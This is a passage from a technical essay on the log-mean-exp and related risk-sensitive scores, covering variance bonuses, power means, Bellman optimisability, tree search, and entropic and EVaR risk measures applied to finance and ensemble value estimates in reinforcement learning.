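The log-mean-exp of K finite numbers is always finite. For a full distribution it may not be, because exp(βx) grows so fast that the average exists only if the upper tail thins out quickly enough. Take values that follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, whose standard deviation is also 1. For β below 1,

LME_β = −(1/β) log(1 − β)

At β = 0.5 this is 1.39, while the short formula gives 1.25. At β = 0.9 the values are 2.56 and 1.45. For β ≥ 1 the exact value is infinite, but the short formula still gives a finite value, such as 1.5 at β = 1.

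If the upper tail thins out more slowly than any exponential, the result is infinite for every positive β. The lognormal distribution, common in models of incomes and asset prices, has such a tail even though its mean, variance and all higher cumulants are finite. If the lower tail is this heavy, the result is −∞ for every negative β, so a cautious agent would judge all such options equally bad. An ensemble drawn from a heavy-tailed belief hides the problem because its result is finite, but that result depends on whether the draws included an extreme value.

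### Variance bonuses and standard-deviation bonuses

For small βσ, an optimistic agent that uses the log-mean-exp adds a bonus of (β/2)σ² to the mean, whereas the upper-confidence score of Chen and colleagues adds λσ. Here λ is a dimensionless number of standard deviations, while β has units of 1/value. Not all papers use β this way. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis cite an earlier criterion in which β multiplies the standard deviation, so a setting of β from one paper can mean something quite different in another.

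Suppose a designer multiplies all rewards by ten without changing λ or β. The means and standard deviations grow tenfold and the variances a hundredfold. With the standard-deviation bonus, B still overtakes A at λ = 1/3. With the log-mean-exp at β = 0.1, A's score rises from 10.02 to 102.0 and B's from 9.68 to 134.0, so the agent switches to B. An agent whose tasks have rewards of very different sizes therefore needs a separate β for each task, while a single λ may work for all of them.

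The variance bonus also shrinks faster than the standard-deviation bonus. With n independent observations, the standard deviation of a belief falls roughly as 1/√n and the variance as 1/n. In O'Donoghue's coin example, the standard deviation falls about ninefold between 10 flips and 1,000, and the variance nearly eightyfold. If the two bonuses are equal after 10 flips, the variance bonus is only about a ninth of the standard-deviation bonus after 1,000.

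The error in an estimate is typically about one standard deviation, and the variance bonus covers an error of that size only while βσ is at least 2. Below that, an agent with a fixed β may abandon a good action after an unlucky start, although it also spends less time rechecking actions whose values are already well estimated. Raising β as σ shrinks makes the bonus shrink more slowly, and choosing β to minimise an upper bound turns the variance bonus into a standard-deviation bonus.

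An advantage of variances is that they add across steps when the uncertainties are independent. Without discounting, 100 independent uncertainties, each with a standard deviation of 1, have a total variance of 100 and so a standard deviation of 10. An agent that collects a standard-deviation bonus at every step would accumulate a bonus of 100. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, warn that accumulating optimistic rewards can severely overestimate the true values. They prove that the variance of a belief about a value obeys its own Bellman equation, with γ² in place of γ. Their proof assumes that the agent never returns to a state within an episode and that its uncertainties about different states are independent.

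In one small example, the true variance is 15.7, and the tightest earlier method estimates it at 21.3. This overestimate raises a variance bonus by 36% but a standard-deviation bonus by only 16%, so accurate uncertainty estimates matter more for a variance bonus.

### Ranking a worse option higher

One action has five estimates of 10, and another has estimates of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 20. The second is at least as good according to every member, so it dominates the first. Its mean is 12 and its variance is 16. At β = −0.5, its mean plus the variance term is 12 − 4 = 8, which is below the dominated action's 10. Its log-mean-exp is 10.44, which is still above 10. Subtracting λ standard deviations from the mean can also rank the dominated action higher, since 12 − 4λ is below 10 for any λ above 0.5.

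Optimistic scores have the corresponding fault. Lowering one of five estimates from 20 to 10 reduces the mean to 18 but adds a variance of 16, and at β = 0.5 the mean plus the variance term rises from 20 to 22. The log-mean-exp falls to 19.56. The derivative of the mean-variance score with respect to one estimate explains both cases:

(1/K)[1 + β(V_k − μ)]

The derivative of the second-order expansion with respect to an estimate is negative when β is negative and the estimate is more than 1/|β| above the mean, or when β is positive and the estimate is more than 1/β below the mean. The corresponding derivative of the log-mean-exp is the softmax weight, which is always positive, so raising an estimate always raises the log-mean-exp.

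Researchers in finance have long had to deal with this flaw. Černý, Ruf and Schweizer (2025), in *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences*, compare a gamble that pays −0.3, 0.6 or 1.2 with equal probability to one that pays 2.4 instead of 1.2. The better gamble has the lower Sharpe ratio (mean divided by standard deviation), 0.802 against 0.811. An investor could raise its ratio to 0.816 by giving away 0.9 when the gamble pays 2.4. They instead score an option by the best mean-variance score it can reach if the investor can discard some of the payoff.

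For the estimates 10, 10, 10, 10 and 20 at β = −0.5, the remedy gives 10.25, correctly above 10. However, it gives the same score if the last estimate is 200, because it discards everything above 12.5. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (2024) notes this weakness. Raising an estimate never lowers the repaired score, but it doesn't always increase it. It always increases the log-mean-exp, though here only slightly, from 10.443 to 10.446 when the last estimate goes from 20 to 200.

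Under both the log-mean-exp and the mean plus a multiple of the variance, the score of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their scores. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) proves that, for bounded quantities, the only scores that both add up in this way and respect dominance are the log-mean-exp and weighted averages of it over different values of β, including the limits. Mean plus a nonzero multiple of the variance is not one of these, so it violates dominance for some bounded quantities. This problem does not arise among Gaussians, which are unbounded, because one Gaussian can dominate another only if their variances are equal. According to *Monotone additive statistics on heavy-tailed convolution semigroups* (2019), for some classes of heavy-tailed distributions the only scores with both properties are positive multiples of the mean, which cannot reflect any attitude to risk.

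## Generalised means, and what singles out the exponential

The log-mean-exp always respects dominance, but so do many other averages. Take any function f that is continuous and strictly monotone, meaning that it always rises or always falls. The quasi-arithmetic mean of K estimates is

M_f = f⁻¹[(1/K) Σ_k f(V_k)]

The formula applies f to each estimate, averages the results and applies the inverse of f to the average. If f is increasing, M_f is the certainty equivalent of an agent with utility function f. Raising any estimate always raises M_f.

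Andrey Kolmogorov and Mitio Nagumo independently proposed these means in 1930 (Morales, Korbel and Rosas, 2023, *Thermodynamics of exponential Kolmogorov-Nagumo averages*). Bruno de Finetti extended their work from equal weights to finite probability distributions. Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya followed de Finetti's approach in their book on inequalities (Dukkipati, Murty and Bhatnagar, *Uniqueness of Nonextensive entropy under Rényi's Recipe*).

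Kolmogorov's key condition was that replacing some of the numbers with their own mean must leave the overall mean unchanged. At β = 0.5, the log-mean-exp of action B's two lowest estimates, 4 and 7, is 6.02, and replacing both with 6.02 leaves B's overall log-mean-exp at 12.07. The median doesn't meet this condition, since B's median is 9, but replacing 9, 10 and 15 with their median of 10 changes the overall median to 10. The softmax-weighted average isn't a quasi-arithmetic mean either, because raising an estimate can lower the average.

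The familiar averages differ only in f:

| f(x) | Mean | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/x | Harmonic | 9.96 | 7.46 |
| log x | Geometric | 9.98 | 8.23 |
| x | Arithmetic | 10 | 9 |
| x² | Power mean, p = 2 | 10.02 | 9.71 |
| exp(−0.5x) | Log-mean-exp, β = −0.5 | 9.90 | 6.61 |
| exp(0.5x) | Log-mean-exp, β = 0.5 | 10.10 | 12.07 |

Two functions give the same mean for every list of numbers exactly when one is a multiple of the other plus a constant. The functions exp(βx), exp(βx)/β and (exp(βx) − 1)/β therefore all produce the log-mean-exp. The third approaches x as β approaches zero, so the arithmetic mean is the β = 0 member of the family.

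### Power means and logarithms

For positive numbers, the power mean with exponent p is

M_p(x) = [(1/K) Σ_k x_k^p]^(1/p)

Since x^p equals exp(p log x), this is a log-mean-exp of logarithms:

M_p(x) = exp(LME_p(log x))

The logarithms of B's estimates are 1.39, 1.95, 2.20, 2.30 and 2.71. Their log-mean-exp at β = 2 is 2.27, and exponentiating gives M_2 = 9.71. The earlier results on limits and monotonicity carry over, so M_p rises from the lowest estimate to the highest as p increases. M_p is the geometric mean at p = 0 and is risk-neutral at p = 1. The parameter p has no units.

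Adding a constant to every value adds the same constant to their log-mean-exp. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the power mean has the corresponding property for multiplication by a positive constant. Morales and colleagues note that only the arithmetic mean has both properties.

At p = 2, B's risk premium is 0.71. Adding 100 to each estimate reduces the premium to 0.06, though the estimates disagree exactly as much as before. The drop follows from the Arrow–Pratt formula, which approximates the premium as half the variance times f″/f′. For a power function, this ratio is (p − 1)/x, so it falls as x rises.

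Economists call the negative of this ratio absolute risk aversion, and multiply it by x to get relative risk aversion. Exponential utility has constant absolute risk aversion, −β, while power utility has constant relative risk aversion, 1 − p. Someone with power utility who would pay 1% of their wealth to avoid a gamble on a tenth of it would still pay 1% if both the wealth and the gamble were ten times larger. That seems reasonable for money, where zero has a clear meaning.

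The zero point of a value function is often arbitrary. In a task that never ends, an extra reward of 1 at every step raises all values by 100 when γ = 0.99. This shouldn't affect what the agent does, but under the power mean it can. B overtakes A at about p = 2.5 on the original estimates, but only at about p = 17.6 when every estimate is 100 higher. Under the log-mean-exp, B overtakes A at β = 0.15 in both cases. The power mean has the advantage when a designer changes the units of reward. Multiplying all rewards by ten doesn't change its ranking, whereas the designer has to divide β by ten to preserve the ranking under the log-mean-exp.

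Negative values cause worse problems. Squaring discards the sign, so at p = 2 an action with estimates −4, −7, −9, −10 and −15 gets the same 9.71 as B. The geometric mean needs logarithms, which are undefined for negative numbers, and the harmonic mean of 1 and −1 requires dividing by zero. The function x³ is strictly monotone on the whole real line, so it does define a mean, but it is convex above zero and concave below it. An agent using it would seek risk when values are positive and avoid risk when they are negative. Adding a constant to make every value positive avoids these problems, but the choice of constant then affects the ranking.

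### Only linear and exponential functions allow shifts

The plain mean and the exponential means are the only generalised means that shift by c whenever every value shifts by c. Dukkipati and colleagues state the theorem that M_f(x + c) = M_f(x) + c holds for all lists of numbers, all weights and all constants c if and only if f is linear or exponential, up to a multiple and an added constant. They credit the proof to Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya's book.

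The argument is short if f is smooth. Shifting the numbers by c and then subtracting c from the result gives the quasi-arithmetic mean of the function f(x + c). If this always equals the mean of f itself, the two functions can differ only by a multiple and a constant:

f(x + c) = a(c) f(x) + b(c)

Differentiating with respect to x removes b(c):

f′(x + c) = a(c) f′(x)

Setting x = 0 shows that a(c) = f′(c)/f′(0), so

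f′(x + c) f′(0) = f′(x) f′(c)

A continuous function that turns sums into products in this way must be an exponential, so f′(x) = f′(0) exp(βx) for some β. If β = 0, f is linear. Otherwise, integrating gives an exponential.

The exponential is also the reason that the log-mean-exp adds up over independent quantities. If X and Y are independent, the average of exp(β(X + Y)) is the product of the two separate averages, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

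LME_β(X + Y) = LME_β(X) + LME_β(Y)

K-learning, an exploration algorithm, relies on this property. A constant is independent of everything, so if a quasi-arithmetic mean is additive over independent quantities, adding a constant to its input must add the same constant to the mean. By the theorem, the only such means are the plain mean and the log-mean-exp.

Requiring additivity without the quasi-arithmetic form also allows the weighted averages of log-mean-exps described in *Monotone additive statistics*. For example, the average of B's values at β = −0.5 and β = 0.5 is 9.34. Such an average can't be a quasi-arithmetic mean, so it fails Kolmogorov's replacement condition. *Two Moments for Risk-Monotone Additive Statistics* (2026) considers distributions for which only finitely many moments need exist, and requires aversion to spreading outcomes around an unchanged mean instead of respect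 for dominance. If the variance exists, the mean minus a multiple of the variance meets these conditions. The case for the exponential therefore depends on which properties a designer insists on.

### Why this suits the Bellman equation

A Bellman equation works backwards from the end of a task, adding the reward at each step to a summary of what follows. So the summary must lead to the right choice whatever the agent has already collected. Suppose A and B are lotteries over the agent's remaining reward, each with five equally likely outcomes, and the agent scores its total reward by the power mean with p = 3. In the final state, B scores 10.33 and A scores 10.04, so backward planning picks B. But if the agent always receives 100 before reaching that state, its total reward scores 109.12 with B and 110.00 with A, so A is the better choice by the same power mean.

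With the log-mean-exp, the 100 adds the same amount to both scores. Howard and Matheson's method for known decision processes relies on this. For a task of fixed length without discounting, the value of action a at step h is

Q_h(s, a) = LME_β(R) + (1/β) log Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) exp(β max over a′ of Q_{h+1}(s′, a′))

where R is the random reward for the step and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching s′. The first term separates from the second because the reward and the next state are independent once s and a are given. Kolmogorov's replacement condition, extended to unequal probabilities, lets the planner represent everything after s′ by a single number.

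In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) prove that no essentially different score works in this way. They assume finite sets of states and actions, a fixed number of steps, no discounting and a known model. Their idealised planner keeps the whole probability distribution of the return from every state, and at each step picks the action whose distribution has the best score. They call a score Bellman optimisable if this planner finds the best policy in every such decision process.

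They prove that any such score must have two properties. If it ranks one distribution above another, it must not reverse that ranking when both are mixed with the same third distribution in the same proportion, or when the same constant is added to both. For each property, they construct a small decision process in which the planner fails if the score lacks it. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, the first property reduces any continuous score to an expected utility. A score is continuous here if a small change in the distribution, measured by how far probability has to move, changes the score only slightly. The second property then leaves only linear and exponential utilities.

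The theorem allows any score that gives the same ranking as a log-mean-exp, such as expected exponential utility itself. It rules out the average of the worst 10% of returns, a popular measure of risk. Quantiles such as the median aren't continuous in the required sense, but they fail the first property and so are excluded as well. A planner can optimise other scores by including the reward collected so far in the state, but Marthe, Garivier and Vernade note that this is much more expensive. (Their "generalized means" are log-mean-exps, not power means.)

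The no-discounting assumption matters. Discounting multiplies later returns by a constant, and

LME_β(cZ) = c × LME_{cβ}(Z)

so an agent that applies the log-mean-exp to its total discounted reward must use the parameter βγ^h at step h. Suppose β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and that A and B are lotteries over the return from the current step onwards. The agent prefers B up to step 11, where the parameter is 0.157, and A from step 12, where it is 0.141. Dynamic programming can still find the best policy, but the policy depends on the time as well as the state.

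The theorem also concerns randomness within a known environment. Disagreement in an ensemble reflects uncertainty about which environment the agent is in, and that uncertainty carries over from one step to the next. The theorem is a good reason to use the log-mean-exp for random returns, but it doesn't prove that an ensemble needs the same rule.

### Power means in tree search

Power means have done well in Monte-Carlo tree search, a planning method that simulates many possible futures and stores the results in a tree of states and actions. The standard version, UCT, explores by adding a bonus to the estimated value of actions with few visits and choosing the action with the highest total. It estimates a state's value by averaging the values of its actions, weighted by visits. This average tends to be too low because it includes poor actions that the search only tried out. Using the maximum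 instead tends to give an estimate that is too high, because the action with the highest value has often had lucky simulations.

Dam, Klink and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Mean Estimation in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, propose a compromise called Power-UCT:

V(s) = [Σ_a (n(s, a)/N(s)) Q(s, a)^p]^(1/p)

where n(s, a) counts the visits to an action and N(s) those to the state. If one action has an estimated value of 0.8 and 75 visits, and another has 0.2 and 25 visits, the average is 0.65, the power mean at p = 2 is 0.70 and the maximum is 0.80. The rule combines different actions, as mellowmax does, and not several estimates of one action.

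They compared it with UCT, with the maximum and with MENTS, which combines action values by a log-sum-exp. In FrozenLake the agent crosses slippery ice and moves as intended only a third of the time. In Copy it reproduces a string of characters, and in PocMan it plays Pac-Man while seeing only its surroundings. The FrozenLake figures are success rates, and the others are discounted total rewards.

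| Task and simulations | Average | Power mean | Maximum | MENTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, 262,144 | 0.69 | 0.81 (p = 2.2) | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Copy with 200 actions, 8,192 | 24.5 | 36.0 (p = 3) | 27.9 | 34.6 |
| PocMan, 65,536 | 32.4 | 53.3 (p = 10) | 15.0 | 51.0 |

MENTS did much better with few simulations on two of the tasks, scoring 0.28 against 0.12 in FrozenLake with 4,096 simulations and 54.1 against 29.1 in PocMan with 1,024. The best exponent p varied widely between tasks, and Dam and colleagues found it by raising p until performance declined. For PocMan, where dying loses the player 100 points, they first rescaled the rewards to lie between 0 and 1. The right p depends on such choices because the power mean is sensitive to the zero point. If both values in the example above were 1 higher, the power mean at p = 2 would exceed the average by 0.02 instead of 0.05.

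By the 2019 convergence result, the error at the root of the tree after n simulations is at most a constant times (log n/n)^(1/p). This bound shrinks much more slowly as p grows, and at p = 10, halving it takes over a thousand times as many simulations. Dam, Maillard and Kaufmann (2024), in *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, call that analysis incomplete because it inherits a flaw from the original proof for UCT. The logarithmic exploration bonus relies on large errors becoming exponentially unlikely, but their probability falls only at a polynomial rate. Dam et al. replace the bonus with C × N(s)^(1/4)/n(s, a)^(1/2), where C is a constant, and prove that the error in the expected root value shrinks as n^(−1/2). Averaging has the same rate, so the argument for p > 1 depends on experiments.

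Their own experiments support a modest advantage for p = 2. On a 4 × 4 FrozenLake grid with 16,384 simulations, the reward was 0.37 with p = 2, against 0.29 for averaging with the same bonus and 0.27 for UCT. By 262,144 simulations, the differences were no longer statistically significant. In Taxi, where the agent must collect passengers, the reward with p = 2 was 2.94 against 1.96 with 16,384 simulations, but it was lower with 4,096 or fewer, and each figure comes from only 20 runs.

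*Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT* (Tran, Mai and colleagues, 2026) lets the search share results when different routes reach the same state after the same number of steps. It proves the n^(−1/2) rate for every fixed, finite p, and lists the need for non-negative rewards as a limitation. The theorem on Bellman optimisability doesn't rule out these guarantees, because the planner's objective is still the ordinary expected return rather than the power mean. As the search concentrates its visits on the best action, the power mean approaches that action's value for any finite p.

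### Recursive utility

Economists also use power means as part of the objective. In recursive utility, an agent defines the value of its future one step at a time, without ever scoring the total reward. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2026), in *On the Bellman equation in recursive stochastic dynamic programming*, study the equation

v(s) = max over a of [(1 − γ)u(s, a)^q + γ M(s, a)^q]^(1/q)

where u is the utility of the present step, M is the certainty equivalent of v at the next state, and q is below 1 and not zero. They take M to be a log-mean-exp with negative β. The outer formula is a weighted power mean of the present and the future, which economists call a CES aggregator, for "constant elasticity of substitution".

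The log-mean-exp sets the agent's attitude to risk, while q sets how willing it is to trade utility now for utility later. In the standard model of discounted utility, a single parameter controls both, so an agent that dislikes risk must also dislike unevenness over time. With γ = 0.9, a present utility of 4 and a certain future worth 9, a weighted average gives 8.5, but q = −1 gives 8.0 because it penalises unevenness over time. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak cite estimates from economic data that suggest q is between −1 and −0.25.

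They prove that the equation has exactly one solution, and that under further continuity conditions a policy depending only on the current state is optimal. The usual proof requires each update to shrink differences between value functions by a fixed factor, which this equation doesn't guarantee. They instead use the property that if every future value falls by some percentage, the updated values fall by a smaller percentage. The same method works when M is a power mean, which gives the Epstein–Zin preferences common in finance.

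The equation avoids the restriction to exponential utility because its objective is not a score of total reward. It requires utilities between two positive bounds, although Jaśkiewicz and Nowak relax the lower bound in some cases where q is positive. An agent that receives penalties would first need a constant added to its rewards, and the size of that constant could change which policy is best.

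## The entropic risk measure in finance

In finance, the log-mean-exp determines how much capital a bank or an insurer should hold against an uncertain position. Föllmer and Knispel (2013), in *Convex Risk Measures*, define the risk of a position as the smallest amount of money that makes it acceptable:

ρ(X) = min{m : X + m is acceptable}

Here X is the net gain at the end of some period, and a supervisor decides what counts as acceptable. The entropic risk measure uses an investor with exponential utility as the standard. A position is acceptable if this investor likes it at least as much as having nothing. Take the utility function 1 − exp(−θx) with θ > 0, which is zero at x = 0. The condition on m is then

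E[1 − exp(−θ(X + m))] ≥ 0

exp(−θm) E[exp(−θX)] ≤ 1

m ≥ (1/θ) log E[exp(−θX)]

The right-hand side of the last line is the entropic risk measure ρ_θ(X), which equals −LME_β(X) at β = −θ.

Suppose an investor pays 10 for a lottery with B's payoffs of 4, 7, 9, 10 and 15, so that the net outcomes are −6, −3, −1, 0 and 5. At θ = 0.5 the certainty equivalent of these net outcomes is 6.61 − 10 = −3.39, so the investor needs capital of 3.39. For lottery A at the same price, the investor needs only 0.10. Insurers use the same formula to price policies, and actuaries call it the exponential premium principle (Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler, 2017, *An Analytical Study of Norms and Banach Spaces*).

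### The axioms, and why scaling fails

In the late 1990s Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath listed properties that a sensible measure of risk should have. Föllmer and Schied (2008), in *Convex and coherent risk measures*, explain them in terms of capital:

- Monotonicity: if X pays at least as much as Y in every scenario, X needs no more capital than Y.
- Cash invariance: adding a sure amount m to a position reduces the capital it needs by m.
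- Convexity: ρ(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≤ λρ(X) + (1 − λ)ρ(Y) for any λ between 0 and 1, so diversification never increases risk.
- Positive homogeneity: a position λ times as large needs λ times as much capital.

A measure with all four properties is coherent. The entropic measure has the first two because the log-mean-exp rises when any estimate rises, and adding a constant to every estimate shifts it by that constant. Diversification also lowers the measured risk. If the investor buys half of lottery B and half of an independent lottery with the same payoffs, the required capital drops from 3.39 to 2.43.

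Positive homogeneity fails, as the capital for larger holdings of B at θ = 0.5 shows.

| Lotteries held (all with the same outcome) | Capital | Capital per lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.39 | 3.39 |
| 2 | 8.90 | 4.45 |
| 10 | 56.8 | 5.68 |

Because ρ_θ(λX) = λρ_{λθ}(X), doubling a position has the same effect on the capital required per unit as doubling the risk aversion. As the position grows, the capital per lottery approaches the worst possible loss of 6.

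*Convex measures of risk and trading constraints* (Föllmer and Schied, 2002) introduced the wider class of convex risk measures, which must satisfy only the first three properties. Two other groups introduced it independently. According to Föllmer and Knispel, one reason for widening the class was that institutions can offset some of their risk by trading, but only within limits. A hedge available for one unit of a position may not be available for ten. Even if the original measure is coherent, the risk that remains after this hedging need not grow in proportion to the position.

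By the theorem on shifts, only linear and exponential utility have certainty equivalents that give a cash-invariant risk measure. *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Stopping Problems in Discrete Time* (2017) notes that a certainty equivalent is positively homogeneous only for logarithmic or power utility. A coherent measure needs both properties, and only linear utility has both, so the expected loss is the only coherent measure that comes from the certainty equivalent of a single utility function.

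### Changing the weights at a price

The log-mean-exp can also be written as a best or worst average over different sets of weights, with a charge for departing from the original ones. Let p be the original weights, which are 1/K each for an ensemble, and let q be any other weights that add up to 1. The softmax weights w_k are now proportional to p_k exp(βV_k), and the earlier relation between them and the values becomes

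V_k = LME_β + (1/β) log(w_k/p_k)

Now average both sides using the weights q. Since log(w_k/p_k) = log(q_k/p_k) − log(q_k/w_k), the average of the logarithm is a difference of two relative entropies:

E_q[V] = LME_β + (1/β) KL(q‖p) − (1/β) KL(q‖w)

Moving one term to the left gives

E_q[V] − (1/β) KL(q‖p) = LME_β − (1/β) KL(q‖w)

The last relative entropy is zero when q = w and positive otherwise. For β > 0 the right-hand side is therefore largest at q = w, and for β < 0 it is smallest there:

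LME_β = max over q of {E_q[V] − (1/β) KL(q‖p)} for β > 0

LME_β = min over q of {E_q[V] + (1/|β|) KL(q‖p)} for β < 0

*Pricing, Hedging and Optimally Designing Derivatives Via Minimization of Risk Measures* (2007) uses this formula to justify the name "entropic". The convexity of the risk measure also follows from the formula. For fixed q, the expression inside the minimum is a linear function of the values plus a constant. A minimum of such functions is concave, and reversing the sign makes it convex.

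For B at β = −1, the total is lowest when q puts 94.4% of the weight on the estimate of 4, 4.7% on 7, 0.6% on 9, 0.2% on 10 and almost nothing on 15.

| Weights q | Mean under q | KL(q‖p) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 9.000 | 0.000 | 9.000 |
| Softmax at β = −0.5 | 5.047 | 0.779 | 5.826 |
| Softmax at β = −1 | 4.187 | 1.365 | 5.552 |
| Everything on 4 | 4.000 | 1.609 | 5.609 |

Going from the third row to the fourth lowers the mean by 0.187 but adds 0.244 to the penalty, so it isn't worthwhile.

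The formula describes a cautious agent that doesn't fully trust its own belief that the five estimates are equally likely, and so evaluates B under less favourable weights. Moving the weights away from that belief incurs a penalty of 1/|β| units of value for each unit of relative entropy. At β = −0.1, putting all the weight on 4 would lower the mean by 5 but incur a penalty of 16.1, so the weights move only a little.

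Grau-Moya and colleagues derive both the maximum and the minimum for an agent that is unsure how its environment works, because it may have started with a bad prior or interpreted its data with the wrong statistical model. Föllmer and Knispel similarly interpret convex risk measures in general, treating the alternative probabilities as stress tests. With a coherent measure, each alternative counts either in full or not at all, so the result is the worst average over a fixed set of alternatives.

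### Entropic value at risk

The most common risk measure in practice is value at risk. At level α, it is the smallest amount of capital that keeps the probability of a shortfall at or below α. Here α is a probability, not the risk-aversion parameter that some papers call α. For values, where larger is better, the corresponding number is a threshold that V falls below with probability at most α.

The log-mean-exp provides such a floor through the Chernoff bound. For β < 0, V is at most x exactly when exp(βV) is at least exp(βx). A positive quantity with mean M reaches a level c with probability at most M/c, so

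P(V ≤ x) ≤ E[exp(βV)]/exp(βx)

Setting the right-hand side equal to α and solving for x gives

x = LME_β(V) − log(1/α)/|β|

Every negative β gives a valid floor, and the highest is the most informative. This is the entropic value at risk, which Ahmadi-Javid (2012), in *Entropic Value-at-Risk*, introduced. Marthe and colleagues write it for rewards instead of losses:

EVaR_α(V) = sup over β < 0 of {LME_β(V) − log(1/α)/|β|}

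The deduction log(1/α)/|β| is large when β is close to zero, and the log-mean-exp is close to the lowest value when β is very negative. The best β lies in between and depends on the distribution. At α = 50%, the best β for A is about −2.1, which gives an EVaR of 9.28. Action B has a wider scatter and a smaller |β|, with β at about −0.46 and an EVaR of 5.23.

*Portfolio Construction with Gaussian Mixture Returns and Exponential Utility via Convex Optimization* (2022) observes that an investor who chooses a portfolio by EVaR is in effect choosing a risk-aversion parameter for exponential utility. The same is true of an agent that chooses actions by EVaR. The action with the highest EVaR also has the highest log-mean-exp at the β that attains its EVaR, if such a β exists.

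For a Gaussian the calculation is short. With b = |β|, the floor is

μ − bσ²/2 − log(1/α)/b

The derivative with respect to b is zero when σ²/2 = log(1/α)/b², so b = √(2 log(1/α))/σ. The two deductions are then equal, and together they give

EVaR_α = μ − σ√(2 log(1/α))

The variance term has become a standard-deviation term because the best β is proportional to 1/σ. An optimistic agent can use the mirror image, the lowest ceiling over β > 0:

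inf over β > 0 of {LME_β(V) + log(1/α)/β} = μ + σ√(2 log(1/α))

At α = 5% the multiple of σ is 2.45. The designer now chooses a probability, which has no units, and multiplying all rewards by ten multiplies the score by ten.

EVaR can also be written as the lowest mean E_q[V] over all weightings q with KL(q‖p) ≤ log(1/α). It therefore puts a fixed limit on the divergence from p, which the log-mean-exp only penalises. The limit doesn't depend on the size of the position, so EVaR is positively homogeneous and, as a measure of losses, coherent.

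The difference is large when many independent risks add up. For 100 independent copies of lottery B, each bought for 10, the entropic measure at θ = 0.5 still requires capital of 3.39 per lottery, because it is additive over independent positions. Föllmer and Knispel prove that under EVaR the capital per position falls towards the expected loss as the number of positions n grows, exceeding it by about σ√(2 log(1/α))/√n. At α = 5%, that gives roughly 1.89 per lottery, including the expected loss of 1.

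### Comparison with value at risk and conditional value at risk

Value at risk is a quantile, so it doesn't depend on how bad the outcomes beyond it are. It can also penalise diversification. For example, two bonds might default independently, each losing 100 with probability 4% and otherwise gaining 2. At α = 5%, either bond alone has a value at risk of −2, so it needs no capital. Holding half of each leads to a loss of at least 49 with probability 7.8%, so the value at risk rises to 49.

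Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, is the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes, and it is a coherent risk measure. The table gives all three measures as floors for V, using the Gaussian formulas from *Portfolio Optimization with Entropic Value-at-Risk* (Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti, 2017).

| Measure | Gaussian, α = 5% | Gaussian, α = 1% | A, α = 50% | B, α = 50% |
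|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value at risk | μ − 1.64σ | μ − 2.33σ | 10 | 9 |
| CVaR | μ − 2.06σ | μ − 2.67σ | 9.6 | 6.2 |
| EVaR | μ − 2.45σ | μ − 3.03σ | 9.28 | 5.23 |

EVaR is never above CVaR at the same level α. CVaR is the lowest mean over weights q that are nowhere more than 1/α times the original weights p. For such weights, log(q_k/p_k) is at most log(1/α), so its average under q, the relative entropy, is too. EVaR is the lowest mean over all weights that meet this relative entropy bound, which is a larger set. For Gaussians, VaR, CVaR and EVaR all equal the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, so a designer could get the same ranking from any of them by adjusting α.

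For other distributions, CVaR and EVaR can rank options differently. CVaR depends only on the worst outcomes. At α = 50%, lowering B's highest estimate from 15 to 10 leaves its CVaR at 6.2 but reduces its EVaR from 5.23 to 5.15. Ahmadi-Javid and Fallah-Tafti make the same point with a Gaussian loss, where an investor could improve every outcome on the better side of the quantile by any amount without changing value at risk or CVaR. They consider EVaR's sensitivity to these better outcomes an advantage. A regulator concerned only with insolvency might reasonably disagree, since higher profits in good years don't help a bank survive a bad one.

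Regulators have mostly used the quantile-based measures. Föllmer and Knispel mention the revised Basel II rules for banks, which added a "stressed" value at risk based on periods of financial turmoil, and the Swiss Solvency Test for insurers, which relies on CVaR. EVaR is harder to calculate by hand. According to *Properties of the entropic risk measure EVaR in relation to selected distributions* (2024), explicit formulas existed only for the normal distribution before that paper, which added formulas for several others, including the Poisson, gamma and Laplace distributions. For an ensemble, a computer only has to search over one number, β, to find EVaR.

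### From money to value estimates

*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues, 2026) applies risk measures to an agent that doesn't know its environment's transition probabilities. Each candidate set of probabilities corresponds to a market scenario, and the policy's value under that set corresponds to the payoff. In the simplest example, the agent receives 1 per step until the process ends, and the unknown probability of continuing is uniform between 0 and 1. If that probability stays fixed and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the value lies between 1 and 10 and averages 2.56. A risk measure turns this distribution into one score, but Benyamine and colleagues prove that few risk measures are compatible with dynamic programming.

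With an ensemble, the probabilities become weights of 1/K on the members. Less evidence supports these weights than a bank's estimates from market data, because they reflect only how many networks the designer trained, so some distrust of them is reasonable. The formula protects only against errors in the weights, since changing them cannot add an estimate that no member made. If all five members estimate 10 and the true value is 2, every choice of q gives 10, and so does the log-mean-exp at every β.

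Ahmadi-Javid and Pichler prove that EVaR at tail probability α equals the worst outcome whenever that outcome has probability α or more. With five equally weighted members, EVaR is therefore the minimum for every α up to 20%. A designer who sets α = 5% and expects the mean minus 2.45 standard deviations will get the minimum instead, and needs more than 20 members to get anything else. CVaR and quantile rules for ensembles have the same problem. The log-mean-exp at a fixed, finite β gives every member some weight.

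The entropic risk measure is not positively homogeneous, which can suit a bank, because a bank that holds ten times as much of an asset may well want more than ten times the capital. For an agent, the dependence on scale is only a nuisance, since changing the units of reward does not change the task, and the designer corrects for it by adjusting β.

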